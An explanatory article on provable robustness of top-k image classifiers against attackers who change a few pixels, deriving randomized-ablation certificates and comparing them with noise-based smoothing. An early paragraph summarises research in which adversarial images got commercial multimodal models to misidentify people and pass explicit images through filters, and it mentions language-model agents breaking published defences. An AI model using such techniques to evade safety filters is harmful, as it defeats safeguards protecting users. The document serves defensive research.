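# Certified robustness of top-k predictions when an attacker changes a few pixels: randomized smoothing under the l0 norm

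## Attacks on a few pixels, top-k predictions and what a certificate promises

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label such as "stop sign" or "tabby cat". An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered on purpose so that the classifier mislabels it, although the alteration would not mislead a person. Researchers in certified robustness look for mathematical proofs that no such alteration exists within a stated limit. Here the limit is on how many pixels the attacker may change, in any way, and the classifier predicts a short list of likely labels instead of a single one.

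Adversarial examples are an old problem in machine learning, and newer models are still vulnerable to them. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used techniques known for over a decade to compute slight image changes on publicly available vision models, then showed the altered images to commercial systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make such systems misidentify a person or let explicit images through, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

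### A few pixels, any values

Another kind of attacker changes only a few pixels but can change them by any amount, so the changes need not be faint. The extreme case is the one-pixel attack, which Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) describe in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*. Their search method, differential evolution, keeps a population of candidates (each one a pixel position and a colour), combines them into new candidates and retains those that bring the classifier closer to an error. It needs only the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the labels. Changing one pixel was enough to produce at least one wrong label on 68.36% of the test images in the Kaggle version of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and on 16.04% of the test images from ImageNet, which has a thousand classes and larger pictures. The first figure somewhat overstates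 the attack's success. On the original CIFAR-10 images, *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) reports success rates of 22.6%, 35.2% and 31.4% on three networks. Researchers have continued to study the attack, and Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) selected 32 studies of it for their survey, *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*.

An attacker who can change a few more pixels can make an unprotected classifier mislabel most images. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports accuracy under the current standard ensemble of few-pixel attacks. A standard CIFAR-10 network labels 5.7% of images correctly when the ensemble may change five pixels, and 0.1% when it may change ten. A standard ImageNet network labels 17.6% correctly at 20 pixels and 2.6% at 50. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and an ImageNet image, at the usual size, has 50,176, so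 50 pixels are about a thousandth of an ImageNet image.

Researchers express limits of this kind with norms, which assign a size to a change. Write δ for the list of changes to an image, one number per pixel for a grey picture. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, give the usual definitions. The l2 norm is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l0 norm is the number of entries of δ that differ from zero, whatever their size. (Strictly it is not a norm, since doubling every change ought to double the size and here leaves it as it was.) Take a picture of three grey pixels, with values between 0 for black and 1 for white, and three ways of altering it:

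| Change to the three pixels | l0 norm | l2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 2 | 1.27 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 0.35 |

The faint overall brightening in the last row is the largest of the three changes by the l0 norm and the smallest by the l2 norm. The two norms differ even more on real images. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, note that an l2 budget of 1.0 allows one pixel to change by 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels to change by 8 levels each.

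The right norm depends on the attacker. Lecuyer and colleagues give a sticker in a self-driving car's field of view as an example of a small l0 change, and a change of lighting as one that other norms describe better. They add that people in the field generally consider spread-out attacks more powerful, because such attacks can more easily stay invisible. An l0 limit does not restrict how visible a change is, but it does restrict how many pixels change, which is easy to picture and can describe an attack that uses a physical object.

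A colour pixel holds three numbers, its red, green and blue channels, so the size of an attack can be counted in pixels or in channels. Changing a pixel from pure red to cyan alters one pixel but three channels. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, count a pixel once however many of its channels differ, and the l0 figures below do the same unless channels are specified. An attacker who can change r pixels can alter up to 3r channels, so a guarantee stated in channels has to reach 3r before it covers r pixels. Levine and Feizi compare their typical ImageNet guarantee, 16 pixels, with a value of 1 from a rival method by Lee and colleagues, and point out that the 1 referred to a single channel of a single pixel.

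### Lists of labels

A top-k classifier returns the k labels it ranks as most likely. With k = 3, it might label a photograph of a husky "malamute, husky, wolf". *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020; presented at ICLR 2022), the central work on the subject, gives examples of where such lists are normal. Cloud image-labelling services, such as Google Cloud Vision or Clarifai, often return several labels so that the customer can make a better-informed choice. Recommender systems suggest several items, and a web search returns several pages.

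The attacker's task depends on k. To remove the right label from the prediction, the attacker has to raise one wrong label above it if the classifier returns one label, but three wrong labels if it returns three, using the same few pixels. Jia and colleagues seek to guarantee only that a given label stays among the top k. With k = 3, that label may slip from first place to third, and the other two may change completely.

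### Surviving attacks and having a proof

If a classifier withstands every attack its designers tried, the most one can say, according to Cohen and colleagues, is that those specific attacks found no adversarial example. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist sPGD, an attack that follows the gradient (the direction in which a small change of the input hurts the classifier most). When attacks may change up to 20 pixels, two versions of sPGD leave 84.0% and 80.5% of the images correctly labelled. An older attack, which picks pixels at random and keeps the changes that help, leaves 61.4%. The paper's own attack combines the two approaches and leaves 58.0%. Another attack might lower the network's accuracy further.

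Later attacks broke most of the early defences. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences without proofs from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. These defences made the gradient useless to an attacker, which stopped attacks that followed it, but the adversarial examples still existed and other methods could find them. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and remark that breaking a single one no longer counts as a research contribution. In the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, an ensemble of language-model agents broke 37% of a set of real published defences. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, attribute this pattern to people designing such defences against particular attacks, so that an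 attacker needs only one route the designers did not consider.

For a given image, label and number r, a certificate guarantees that the label stays in the classifier's answer for every altered image that differs from the original in at most r pixels. There are too many such images to check one by one, since a CIFAR-10 image has about 9.3 trillion different sets of five pixels, and each pixel in a set can take any of nearly 17 million colours. The guarantee therefore has to come from an argument about the classifier. Such arguments usually establish less robustness than the classifier has, so a certificate is a lower bound on robustness. Attacks provide the upper bound. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi proved that their classifier withstands 8 changed pixels on the median image, and their attack needed 31, so the classifier's actual robustness lies somewhere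 between those figures.

By definition, the certificate covers only changes to at most r pixels, so it does not cover a slight rotation, which alters most pixels of a photograph. It also guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. For example, Cullen and colleagues mention a classifier that returns the same class for every input, which is certified on every image even though it is useless.

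### Votes over randomized copies

Many methods for proving robustness trace the effect of a change through the network layer by layer. Cohen and colleagues report that, as of 2019, none of these had worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing uses only the network's outputs. It makes many randomly altered copies of the image, and an ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, labels each one. Each label counts as a vote. A label's vote share is the probability that the base classifier gives that label to a random copy, and the smoothed classifier returns the k labels with the largest vote shares.

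The proof relies on the random disturbance being much larger than the attack. Disturbed copies of the original image and of the attacked image then have such similar distributions that the attack can change each label's vote share by only a limited amount, whatever the base classifier. If the limit is 0.1, a label with a share of 0.7 keeps at least 0.6, a rival with 0.3 reaches at most 0.4, and the label still ranks above the rival.

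Earlier researchers had used such votes as a defence without a proof. Lecuyer and colleagues supplied one in 2018, and they took it from an unexpected quarter. Differential privacy is a technique for answering questions about a database with enough randomness that changing one row barely affects the distribution of answers. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the rows, and obtained the first certified defence that worked for a large ImageNet network. Their bound was loose, meaning that the smoothed classifier was always more robust than the bound indicated. Li and colleagues improved it, and in 2019 Cohen and colleagues found the exact answer for Gaussian noise, the bell-shaped kind, added to every pixel. If the leading label has vote share pA, the runner-up has pB and the noise has standard deviation σ, the leading label cannot change within an l2 distance of

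R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. They also proved that the vote shares alone can support no larger R, which is what "tight" means in this literature. Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, extended the formula from one label to k.

These l2 results help little against an attacker who changes a few pixels. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the formula gives R = 0.64. Turning one colour pixel from black to white changes three channels by 1 each, an l2 distance of √3, or about 1.73, so even 90% of the votes does not guarantee the label against a change to one pixel. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues could guarantee the correct label for 49% of the test images at distance 0.5, but for only 19% at distance 2.0. Levine and Feizi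 therefore hid most of the image's pixels at random instead of adding noise, a procedure they called randomized ablation. The central paper by Jia, Wang and colleagues applies this procedure to top-k predictions. Its main result is a guarantee that the correct label stays among the top three predictions for 69.2% of ImageNet test images when an attacker changes five pixels.

### Radius, accuracy and median

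The certified radius of a label on an image is the largest number of changed pixels for which the method proves that the label stays in the top k predictions. Certified top-k accuracy at r is the fraction of test images whose true label has a certified radius of at least r. The median certified radius is the largest r at which this accuracy is at least 50%.

The example below uses an imaginary test set of five images. For image C with k = 1, the proof succeeds for zero or one changed pixels but fails for two, so the radius is 1. A dash means the true label is not in the top k even for the unmodified image. A radius of 0, which does not occur here, would mean the label is in the top k but is not guaranteed to stay there if one pixel changes.

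| Image | Rank of the true label, no attack | Certified radius, k = 1 | Certified radius, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| D | 2 | – | 1 |
| E | 5 | – | – |

For k = 1, three of the five images have a radius of at least 1, so certified top-1 accuracy at one pixel is 60%. It falls to 40% at two pixels, 20% at three and 0% at four. The median certified radius is 1, the largest r at which certified accuracy is at least 50%. For k = 3, certified accuracy is 80% at one pixel, 60% at two and three, and 40% at four, so the median is 3. If an attacker changes up to three pixels in every image, the true label can be missing from the top three for at most two of the five images, and for one of those it was already missing before the attack.

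The k = 1 column repeats an example that Levine and Feizi chose to show that misclassified images have to stay in the count when taking the median, ranked below every other value. Dropping the misclassified images D and E would leave 1, 2 and 3, and give a median of 2. On hard datasets, dropping misclassified images makes a large difference. In one of Levine and Feizi's ImageNet experiments, the median certified radius was 16 pixels over all test images and 33 over the 61% that the classifier got right.

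## Randomized ablation and the votes an attacker can change

Randomized ablation hides most of an image before the base classifier labels it. Levine and Feizi choose e of the image's d pixels uniformly at random, keep those, and replace the rest with a value that stands for "no information". The base classifier's label for this ablated copy is one vote.

Changing a pixel can affect only the copies that keep it. If an image has ten pixels and each copy keeps two, there are 45 possible copies, one for each pair of pixels. Suppose the base classifier labels 36 of them "cat", a vote share of 0.8, and an attacker then repaints one pixel. Nine copies contain that pixel. The other 36 are unchanged, so their labels stay the same. At worst, all nine affected copies were "cat" votes and now go to "dog". "Cat" still has 27 of the 45 votes, more than half. If the attacker repaints two pixels, 17 copies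 contain at least one of them, and only 19 "cat" votes are certain to remain. That is less than half, so the guarantee covers only one changed pixel.

A real image has too many copies to count this way. For a CIFAR-10 image with 50 of its 1,024 pixels kept, there are about 3 × 10^85 copies. Levine and Feizi therefore estimate the vote shares from a sample, usually of 10,000 copies per image. The derivation below treats the shares as known.

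### Labelling an image from a few of its pixels

The method is useful only if the base classifier can label images that are almost entirely blank. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) had already tested this in *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* by removing 90% of the values in each CIFAR-10 image at random. A network trained on such images still labelled 81.1% of the test images correctly, against 93.9% for a network that used whole images. On a collection of German traffic signs, accuracy fell by only about 4 percentage points. They attribute these results to the strong correlation between neighbouring pixels, which means that a pixel adds little once the network has the one next to it.

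A network can apparently learn to use scattered pixels directly, without filling in the missing ones from what it learned about complete images. To test this, Hosseini and colleagues trained a network to label sparse images correctly while giving every label equal probability on the complete ones. It still reached 78.9% accuracy on the sparse images.

They proposed the procedure as a defence and tested it against attacks, but gave no proof. They also removed each pixel's red, green and blue values independently. With 90% of the values removed, a pixel still shows at least one of its three values with probability 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, so an attacker who controls whole pixels would influence far more than 10% of the copies per pixel. Levine and Feizi keep or hide each pixel as a whole, which is one reason their guarantee can count pixels instead of channels.

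Hidden pixels need a value that no visible pixel can have. If the method painted them black, the base classifier could not distinguish them from pixels that are black in the original image. Those pixels carry information, since a black pixel in MNIST usually means that the pen did not pass there. Levine and Feizi solve this by doubling the number of channels. A grey pixel with brightness s becomes the pair (s, 1 − s), so white is (1, 0), black is (0, 1) and middle grey is (0.5, 0.5). A hidden pixel is (0, 0), which no shade of grey can produce. A colour pixel gets six channels: red, green, blue, and one minus each of them. These add up to 3 for every colour and to 0 for a hidden pixel. The only change to the network is a first layer that accepts the extra channels.

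Levine and Feizi wanted the marker for a hidden pixel to be equally far from every colour, so that the network would not treat the pixel as more like white than black. This holds on CIFAR-10 if distance is measured as the sum of the differences in each channel. On ImageNet they rescaled the colours before encoding them, so the marker is still distinct from every colour but no longer equally far from all of them.

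The encoding matters less than this reasoning suggests. When Levine and Feizi filled hidden pixels with the average colour of the training images and kept the usual channels, accuracy on MNIST fell from 96.72% to 96.27%, and the median certified radius fell from 8 pixels to 7. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 78.25% to 77.71% and the median stayed at 7. They point out that the average value need not be common. In MNIST it is a dark grey, while most pixels are close to black or white, so the network can still recognise most hidden pixels as hidden. The guarantee holds with either encoding because it requires only that the method overwrite every hidden pixel with a value that does not depend on the image.

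The base classifier learns from ablated images with the same number of kept pixels as at test time. For speed, Levine and Feizi hide the same pixels in all images of a minibatch, the group of images processed together in one training step. Using a fixed number of kept pixels may not be the best choice. When Hosseini and colleagues varied the proportion of values removed during training between 0 and 100%, they obtained 83.0% accuracy instead of 81.1% on images with 90% of the values removed.

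Levine and Feizi unexpectedly found that the base classifier memorised its training set, even though every training step uses a fresh random selection of pixels and the network hardly ever receives the same ablated image twice. With 75 pixels kept on CIFAR-10, it labelled 99.3% of ablated training images correctly but only 74.1% of ablated test images. Replacing ResNet18 with the larger ResNet50 narrowed this gap slightly when 50 or more pixels were kept. They still used ResNet18 to compute their CIFAR-10 certificates, because running ResNet50 10,000 times per image required too much computation for the small gain.

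Voting corrects some of the base classifier's errors. The base classifier's 74.1% accuracy is measured on single ablated copies, some of which happen to keep uninformative pixels. The smoothed classifier combines the votes from many copies of the same image, and it was right on 78.25% of the test images. With only 25 pixels kept, voting raised accuracy by more, from 57.7% to 68.4%.

### How many votes can change

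Write C(d, e) for the number of ways to choose e pixels from d. The method picks one of these sets at random, all with equal probability. Suppose that the attacker has changed r pixels. The chosen set contains none of them if all its e pixels come from the d − r unchanged ones, and there are C(d − r, e) such sets. The probability that a copy keeps at least one changed pixel is therefore

Δ(r) = 1 − C(d − r, e) / C(d, e).

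The fraction is easier to compute as a product of r factors:

C(d − r, e) / C(d, e) = (d − e)/d · (d − e − 1)/(d − 1) · … · (d − e − r + 1)/(d − r + 1).

The first factor is the probability that the first changed pixel is hidden. The next factor is the probability that the second changed pixel is hidden too, given that the first is, and so on. For a single changed pixel, Δ(1) is e/d, the fraction of pixels that the method keeps. For the ten-pixel image with two changed pixels, the product is 8/10 · 7/9 = 28/45, which gives Δ(2) = 17/45, as counted above.

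Levine and Feizi prove that no label's vote share can move by more than Δ(r). Call the original image x, the altered image x′, and the vote shares of label i on these two images p(x) and p(x′). Each vote share is the sum of two parts:

- the probability that the copy keeps no changed pixel and the base classifier gives it label i
- the probability that the copy keeps at least one changed pixel and the base classifier gives it label i

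The part without changed pixels is the same for x and x′. If a copy keeps none of the changed pixels, then both images yield an identical copy, and the base classifier gives identical copies the same label. The part with changed pixels may differ between the images, but in both it lies between 0 and Δ(r), because the whole event has probability Δ(r). Two numbers between 0 and Δ(r) differ by at most Δ(r), so

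|p(x′) − p(x)| ≤ Δ(r).

The proof assumes that the base classifier is deterministic and that the choice of which pixels to keep does not depend on the image. It assumes nothing about the network's architecture or the colours the attacker chooses, and the bound holds even if the attacker has full knowledge of the network. The bound also covers attacks that change fewer than r pixels, because the probability of keeping a changed pixel is then smaller.

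The table gives Δ(r) for the settings that Jia and colleagues use by default.

| Changed pixels r | Δ(r) on CIFAR-10 (d = 1,024, e = 50) | Δ(r) on ImageNet (d = 50,176, e = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.049 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.095 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 0.140 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 0.182 | 0.077 |
| 5 | 0.222 | 0.096 |

An attacker who changes five pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, 0.5% of the image, can thus influence at most 22.2% of the votes. The ImageNet values are less than half as large because the method keeps only 2.0% of the pixels there, instead of 4.9%. The ImageNet classifier still receives twenty times as many pixels per copy, which is why larger images are easier to protect against a fixed number of changed pixels. The values grow slightly more slowly than in proportion to r because some copies keep two or more of the changed pixels but still count as only one vote each.

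### Two certificates for a single label

Levine and Feizi derive two conditions under which the leading label stays in first place. The simpler one, which may be called the majority certificate, requires that the label keep more than half of the votes after losing as many as possible:

p − Δ(r) > 0.5,

where p is its vote share on the original image. No rival can then overtake it, however the other votes are distributed. On CIFAR-10 with 50 pixels kept, a label needs more than 54.9% of the votes for a radius of one pixel and more than 72.2% for five. On ImageNet with 1,000 pixels kept, 59.6% is enough for five.

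The other condition, the gap certificate, also uses the vote share q of the runner-up. At worst the leading label loses Δ(r) and the runner-up gains Δ(r), so the leader stays ahead if

p − q > 2Δ(r).

With only two labels, q equals 1 − p and the two certificates coincide. With more labels, the gap certificate can be considerably stronger. For example, suppose the leading label on a CIFAR-10 image has 60% of the votes, the runner-up has 20% and several other labels share the rest. The majority certificate holds for two changed pixels, because 0.6 − 0.095 is just above one half, but not for three. The gap certificate holds for four, because the gap of 0.4 exceeds twice 0.182, but not for five, because 0.4 is less than twice 0.222.

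In practice this advantage can shrink or disappear. The vote shares are estimates, and the gap certificate requires a lower bound on the leader's share and upper bounds on all its rivals' shares that hold at the same time. The more labels there are, the looser these bounds have to be. Levine and Feizi used the majority certificate in their experiments for this reason, and because they could then reuse the sampling procedure that Cohen and colleagues had developed for Gaussian noise.

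Both certificates bound each label separately. This is enough for a single leading label, but for a list of labels it leaves out the constraint that a changed copy can vote for only one rival.

### Choosing how many pixels to keep

Keeping more pixels makes the base classifier more accurate, but each changed pixel also appears in more copies. The majority certificate can never succeed at a radius where Δ(r) is 0.5 or more, even if all copies receive the same label, because a vote share cannot exceed 1. The last column of the following table gives the resulting upper limit on the radius, calculated from the formula for Δ(r). The other columns are Levine and Feizi's results on CIFAR-10.

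| Pixels kept (of 1,024) | Images labelled correctly | Median certified radius | Largest radius possible with a unanimous vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 68.41% | 6 | 27 |
| 50 | 74.21% | 7 | 13 |
| 75 | 78.25% | 7 | 9 |
| 100 | 80.91% | 6 | 6 |
| 125 | 83.25% | 5 | 5 |
| 150 | 85.22% | 4 | 4 |

With 25 pixels kept, the formula would allow a radius of 27, but the votes are so scattered that the median image reaches only 6. With 100 or more pixels kept, the median image already reaches the formula's limit, so a better base classifier could label more images correctly but could not raise the median radius. Better training would help most at the top of the table, where the copies keep few pixels and the median radius is far below the limit.

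The same pattern holds on MNIST over a wider range. When the method keeps only 10 of the 784 pixels, it labels 74.9% of the digits correctly, but the median certified radius is 0. The median rises to 8 pixels when the method keeps 40 or 45, with an accuracy of 96.7% at 45. When it keeps 100, accuracy is 98.75% but the median falls to 4.

On ImageNet, most of the correctly labelled images have radii near the limit set by unanimous votes. With 500, 1,000 and 2,000 pixels kept, that limit is 69, 34 and 17 pixels, and the median radii among images certified for the correct label were 63, 33 and 16. When the classifier is right about a photograph, it tends to be right on nearly every ablated copy of it. However, it labels only 52.75%, 61.00% and 62.50% of photographs correctly at the three settings, against 76.15% for the same kind of network without any protection. On CIFAR-10 the unprotected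 network reaches 93.02%, so keeping 75 pixels lowers ordinary accuracy by almost 15 percentage points.

### Blank pixels or random ones

Instead of blanking pixels, one can replace them with random values. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) developed a certificate for this kind of noise at about the same time, in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. Their method keeps each channel value of an image with a fixed probability, and otherwise replaces it with one of the 255 other possible values, all equally likely. In a black-and-white image, where a pixel has only two possible values, replacing a value means flipping it.

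The base classifier then cannot tell which values are genuine. Suppose the method keeps a value with probability 0.1 and all colours are equally common. If a channel of the noisy copy is 200, its original value was 200 with probability 0.1, and each of the other 255 values has probability about 0.0035. So 200 is by far the best guess, but it is wrong nine times out of ten. In an ablated copy, by contrast, every visible pixel is genuine and every other pixel is marked as missing.

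Levine and Feizi quantify this difference for images of ImageNet size, counting the 150,528 channel values separately, as Lee and colleagues do. With a keeping probability of 0.1, the noise method needs a vote share of 0.596 to guarantee a label against one changed value. With the same required share, ablation can keep up to 14,521 values, or 9.6% of them, slightly fewer than the noise method keeps on average. Each kept value in an ablated copy contributes 8 bits of information about the original, so the copy contains 116,168 bits in all, more than twice the approximately 50,590 bits in a noisy copy.

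This calculation assumes that all images are equally likely, which Levine and Feizi acknowledge is untrue of photographs. In a photograph, genuine values resemble their neighbours more often than random ones do, so a network could identify some of the genuine values. But the measured accuracies are consistent with the calculation. When Lee and colleagues kept 10% of the values, the true label provably won more than half of the votes on only 35.0% of their ImageNet test images, before any attack. With 2% of the pixels kept and the rest blank, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of their test images against 16 changed pixels, which requires a vote share of about 77%. Both used ResNet50.

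Levine and Feizi compare the best median certified radii of the two methods as follows:

| Dataset | Random replacement (Lee and colleagues) | Ablation (Levine and Feizi) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 pixels | 8 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1 channel | 16 pixels |

The ImageNet row mixes channels and pixels. Lee and colleagues certified 53.8% of their test images against one changed channel but only 33.8% against three, the number in a pixel, so their median in whole pixels is 0. Ablation's guarantee for 16 pixels also covers any 16 channels, since these lie in at most 16 pixels. Ablation therefore leads by 16 to 1 in channels and 16 to 0 in pixels. Differences in sampling do not explain the result either. Lee and colleagues drew 100,000 copies per image and required 99.9% confidence, and when Levine and Feizi repeated their MNIST and ImageNet certifications under those conditions, their medians did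 not change. Jia and colleagues later compared the methods in whole pixels on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and ablation again did much better.

In theory, random replacement has an advantage over ablation because any noisy copy of the altered image could also have come from the original, even if the probability is tiny. A vote share close enough to 1 can therefore certify any radius short of the whole image, whereas ablation cannot certify a radius once Δ(r) reaches one half. But as the radius grows, the share that random replacement requires soon becomes too high to establish by sampling. When Lee and colleagues kept half of the values on ImageNet, they certified 38.8% of the images against two changed channels and none against three. Three channels require a share of about 0.99999, and even 100,000 unanimous votes cannot establish a share that high at 99.9% confidence.

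The noise certificate is also harder to compute. Lee and colleagues group the possible noisy copies by the ratio between the probability of obtaining each copy from the original image and the probability of obtaining it from the altered one. They then work out how the least robust classifier with the observed vote share would label each group. Ablation produces only three groups: copies that can come only from the original, only from the altered image, or from both. With random replacement, the number of groups can grow with the square of the number of values in the image. On ImageNet, the computation took about four days for each radius and noise level, although the result could be reused for all images of that size.

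### Data that consist mostly of zeros

Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, avoided this computation by leaving the unchanged values out of the grouping, since only the changed values affect the ratio. On ImageNet, they obtained the same certified accuracies for random replacement as Lee and colleagues, and computed the certificate from the vote shares in 2.5 milliseconds.

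Bojchevski and colleagues were mainly interested in data in which almost all entries are zeros, such as graphs, where ablation loses its advantage. A network of scientific papers that cite one another, for example, can be written as a list of zeros and ones, with a one for each link. In one citation network of 2,810 papers, flipping 1% of the entries at random would add about 28 false links per paper, while the average paper has six real ones. They therefore use two probabilities, a low one for turning zeros into ones and a high one for turning ones into zeros. The method of Lee and colleagues, which replaces entries at random with a single probability, is a special case.

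Bojchevski and colleagues compared the three methods on a network that classifies the nodes of a graph, with an attacker who changes the nodes' yes-or-no attributes. The average certified radius was 2.01 for ablation with 20% of the entries kept and 2.03 for flipping every entry with probability 0.1. Flipping zeros with probability 0.01 and ones with probability 0.6 gave an average radius of 9.99 against an attacker who only deletes ones and 3.38 against one who only adds them. So the advantage of blanking over random replacement does not hold for all data, and a method fitted to sparse data can beat both by a wide margin. On images, they compared their noise only with other noise methods, so their results are not evidence against ablation's advantage there. They also describe the ablation certificate as loose, giving up some robustness for speed. Jia and colleagues have since proved that,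 apart from a rounding step, the gap certificate is the best possible one for a single label when only the vote shares are known.

*Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (Scholten, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2023) selects pixels at random, as ablation does, but adds noise to them instead of blanking them. An extra channel marks the selected pixels, so the base classifier can tell which ones are noisy, as it cannot under random replacement. Against attackers limited in both the number of pixels they change and the total size of the change, this gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than ablation or noise alone. With Gaussian noise, the guarantee requires the limit on size. If an attacker can set the chosen pixels to any value, the method has to hide those pixels completely.

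## Why top-k certificates differ from top-1 certificates

To push a label out of the top three, an attacker needs three other labels to rank above it, and each altered vote can go to only one of them. Jia and colleagues' theorem for top-k predictions accounts for this constraint. It never certifies robustness to fewer changed pixels than a label-by-label calculation does, and it often certifies robustness to more.

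Suppose each ablated copy of a CIFAR-10 dog image keeps 50 of the 1,024 pixels, and the base classifier labels 40% of the copies "dog", 30% "cat", 15% "horse", 10% "deer" and 5% "frog". If the smoothed classifier returns one label, the gap certificate holds for one changed pixel because the gap of 0.10 between "dog" and "cat" exceeds 2Δ(1), which is 0.098. It fails for two changed pixels because 2Δ(2) is 0.191.

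### Bounding each rival on its own

Now let the classifier return three labels. The simplest approach is to apply the bound of Levine and Feizi to every label separately: after the attack, "dog" has at least 0.40 − Δ(r), and each rival has at most its old share plus Δ(r). "Dog" is certain to stay in the top three if it still beats "deer", its third-strongest rival. "Frog" is weaker than "deer", so only "cat" and "horse" could then be ahead of "dog". The condition is

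0.40 − Δ(r) > 0.10 + Δ(r),

which holds as long as Δ(r) is below 0.15, and so for three changed pixels.

This reasoning is valid, but it overestimates the attacker. With four changed pixels, Δ(4) is 0.182. The separate bounds allow "cat" to reach 0.482, "horse" 0.332 and "deer" 0.282, while "dog" falls to 0.218. These four shares add up to 1.31, although the shares of all labels cannot exceed 1 in total, because the calculation adds the same 18.2% of the votes to each of "cat", "horse" and "deer".

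A real attacker would not give "cat" any votes, because its 30% is already more than the 21.8% that "dog" has left. The attacker also needs both "horse" and "deer" to overtake "dog", and has to divide the 18.2% between them.

*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) computes such a division one vote at a time. It studies a different defence, an ensemble in which each model uses a separate group of features, but this defence also decides by vote. The algorithm repeatedly moves one vote from the label under attack to the label currently ranked k + 1, the highest-ranked label outside the top k.

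If 100 voters split in the same shares as for the dog image, the attacker first moves five votes from "dog" to "deer", which brings "deer" level with "horse" at 15, and then moves votes from "dog" to "horse" and "deer" in turn. After 18 votes have moved, "cat" has 30, "dog" has 22, and one of "horse" and "deer" has 22 and the other 21, so "dog" is still in the top three. The nineteenth vote leaves "dog" with 21, behind "horse" and "deer" with 22 each, and so out of the top three. The guarantee therefore covers 18 changed votes, and the paper proves that no other way of moving votes would push the label out sooner.

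For k = 1, the changed votes always go to the runner-up, and the number of votes that can change without altering the prediction is roughly half the gap between the top two labels. For larger k, the label in place k + 1 can change from one step to the next. According to *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, this is the obstacle to an equally compact formula for top-k predictions.

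### The least robust classifier with the same votes

Randomized ablation deals with vote shares instead of a hundred separate voters, and the attacker's influence is spread over an enormous number of possible copies. To find out what the attacker can achieve at worst, Jia and colleagues use the three groups of copies that ablation produces, which they call regions:

| Region | What the copy shows | Probability for the original image | Probability for the altered image |
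|---|---|---|---|
| Original only | at least one changed pixel, in its old colour | Δ(r) | 0 |
| Shared | no changed pixel | 1 − Δ(r) | 1 − Δ(r) |
| Altered only | at least one changed pixel, in its new colour | 0 | Δ(r) |

Within each region, all copies are equally likely, because the method chooses every set of e pixels with the same probability. When an attacker changes four pixels of a CIFAR-10 image, the original and attacked images share 81.8% of their copies. The attack replaces the other 18.2% with new copies, which the base classifier may label in any way.

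The vote shares show how many copies receive the label "dog" but not which ones, so the proof has to assume the least favourable arrangement. The Neyman-Pearson lemma identifies it. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published the lemma in 1933 as a result about statistical tests, which are used to decide which of two sources a sample came from. Suppose there is a limit on how often a test may wrongly attribute a sample to the second source when it came from the first. The best test within that limit attributes to the second source the samples whose probability under the second source is highest relative to their probability under the first. Cohen and colleagues used the lemma to obtain their radius for Gaussian noise.

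For smoothing, the two sources are the original image and the altered one. Scholten and colleagues describe the least robust classifier as one that gives the label to copies that are likely to come from the original image but unlikely to come from the altered one. Lee and colleagues construct this classifier greedily. They give the label to one region after another, starting with the copies most likely to come from the original image relative to the altered one, until the known vote share is used up.

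With ablation, an exchange argument shows why this is the worst case. If the base classifier labels a shared copy "dog" and an original-only copy "cat", swapping the two labels leaves the original image's vote shares unchanged. But the altered image loses a "dog" vote, because the original-only copy does not occur there, so the classifier becomes less robust. The least robust classifier allows no such swap, so it labels all original-only copies "dog" before it labels any shared copy "dog". It also labels no altered-only copy "dog", because that would add "dog" votes after the attack without counting towards the label's share before it.

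If "dog" has a share of p on the original image, Δ(r) of this comes from original-only copies, and the attack removes it. The remaining p − Δ(r) comes from shared copies and survives. If p is smaller than Δ(r), the label may lose its whole share. Lee and colleagues found the same expression for noise drawn uniformly from a box around the image, where the possible copies also fall into these regions.

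Real classifiers are unlikely to reach this worst case. If the "dog" votes were spread evenly over the copies, only 40% of the original-only copies would be labeled "dog", and changing four pixels would make "dog" lose at most about 7% of all votes instead of 18%. But the attacker chooses the pixels, and may pick those the "dog" votes depend on. A certificate that uses only the vote shares cannot rule this out.

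For a rival, the least favourable arrangement is the reverse. All of its votes on the original image come from shared copies, so it keeps them and also gains all the altered-only copies. Its share rises from q to q + Δ(r).

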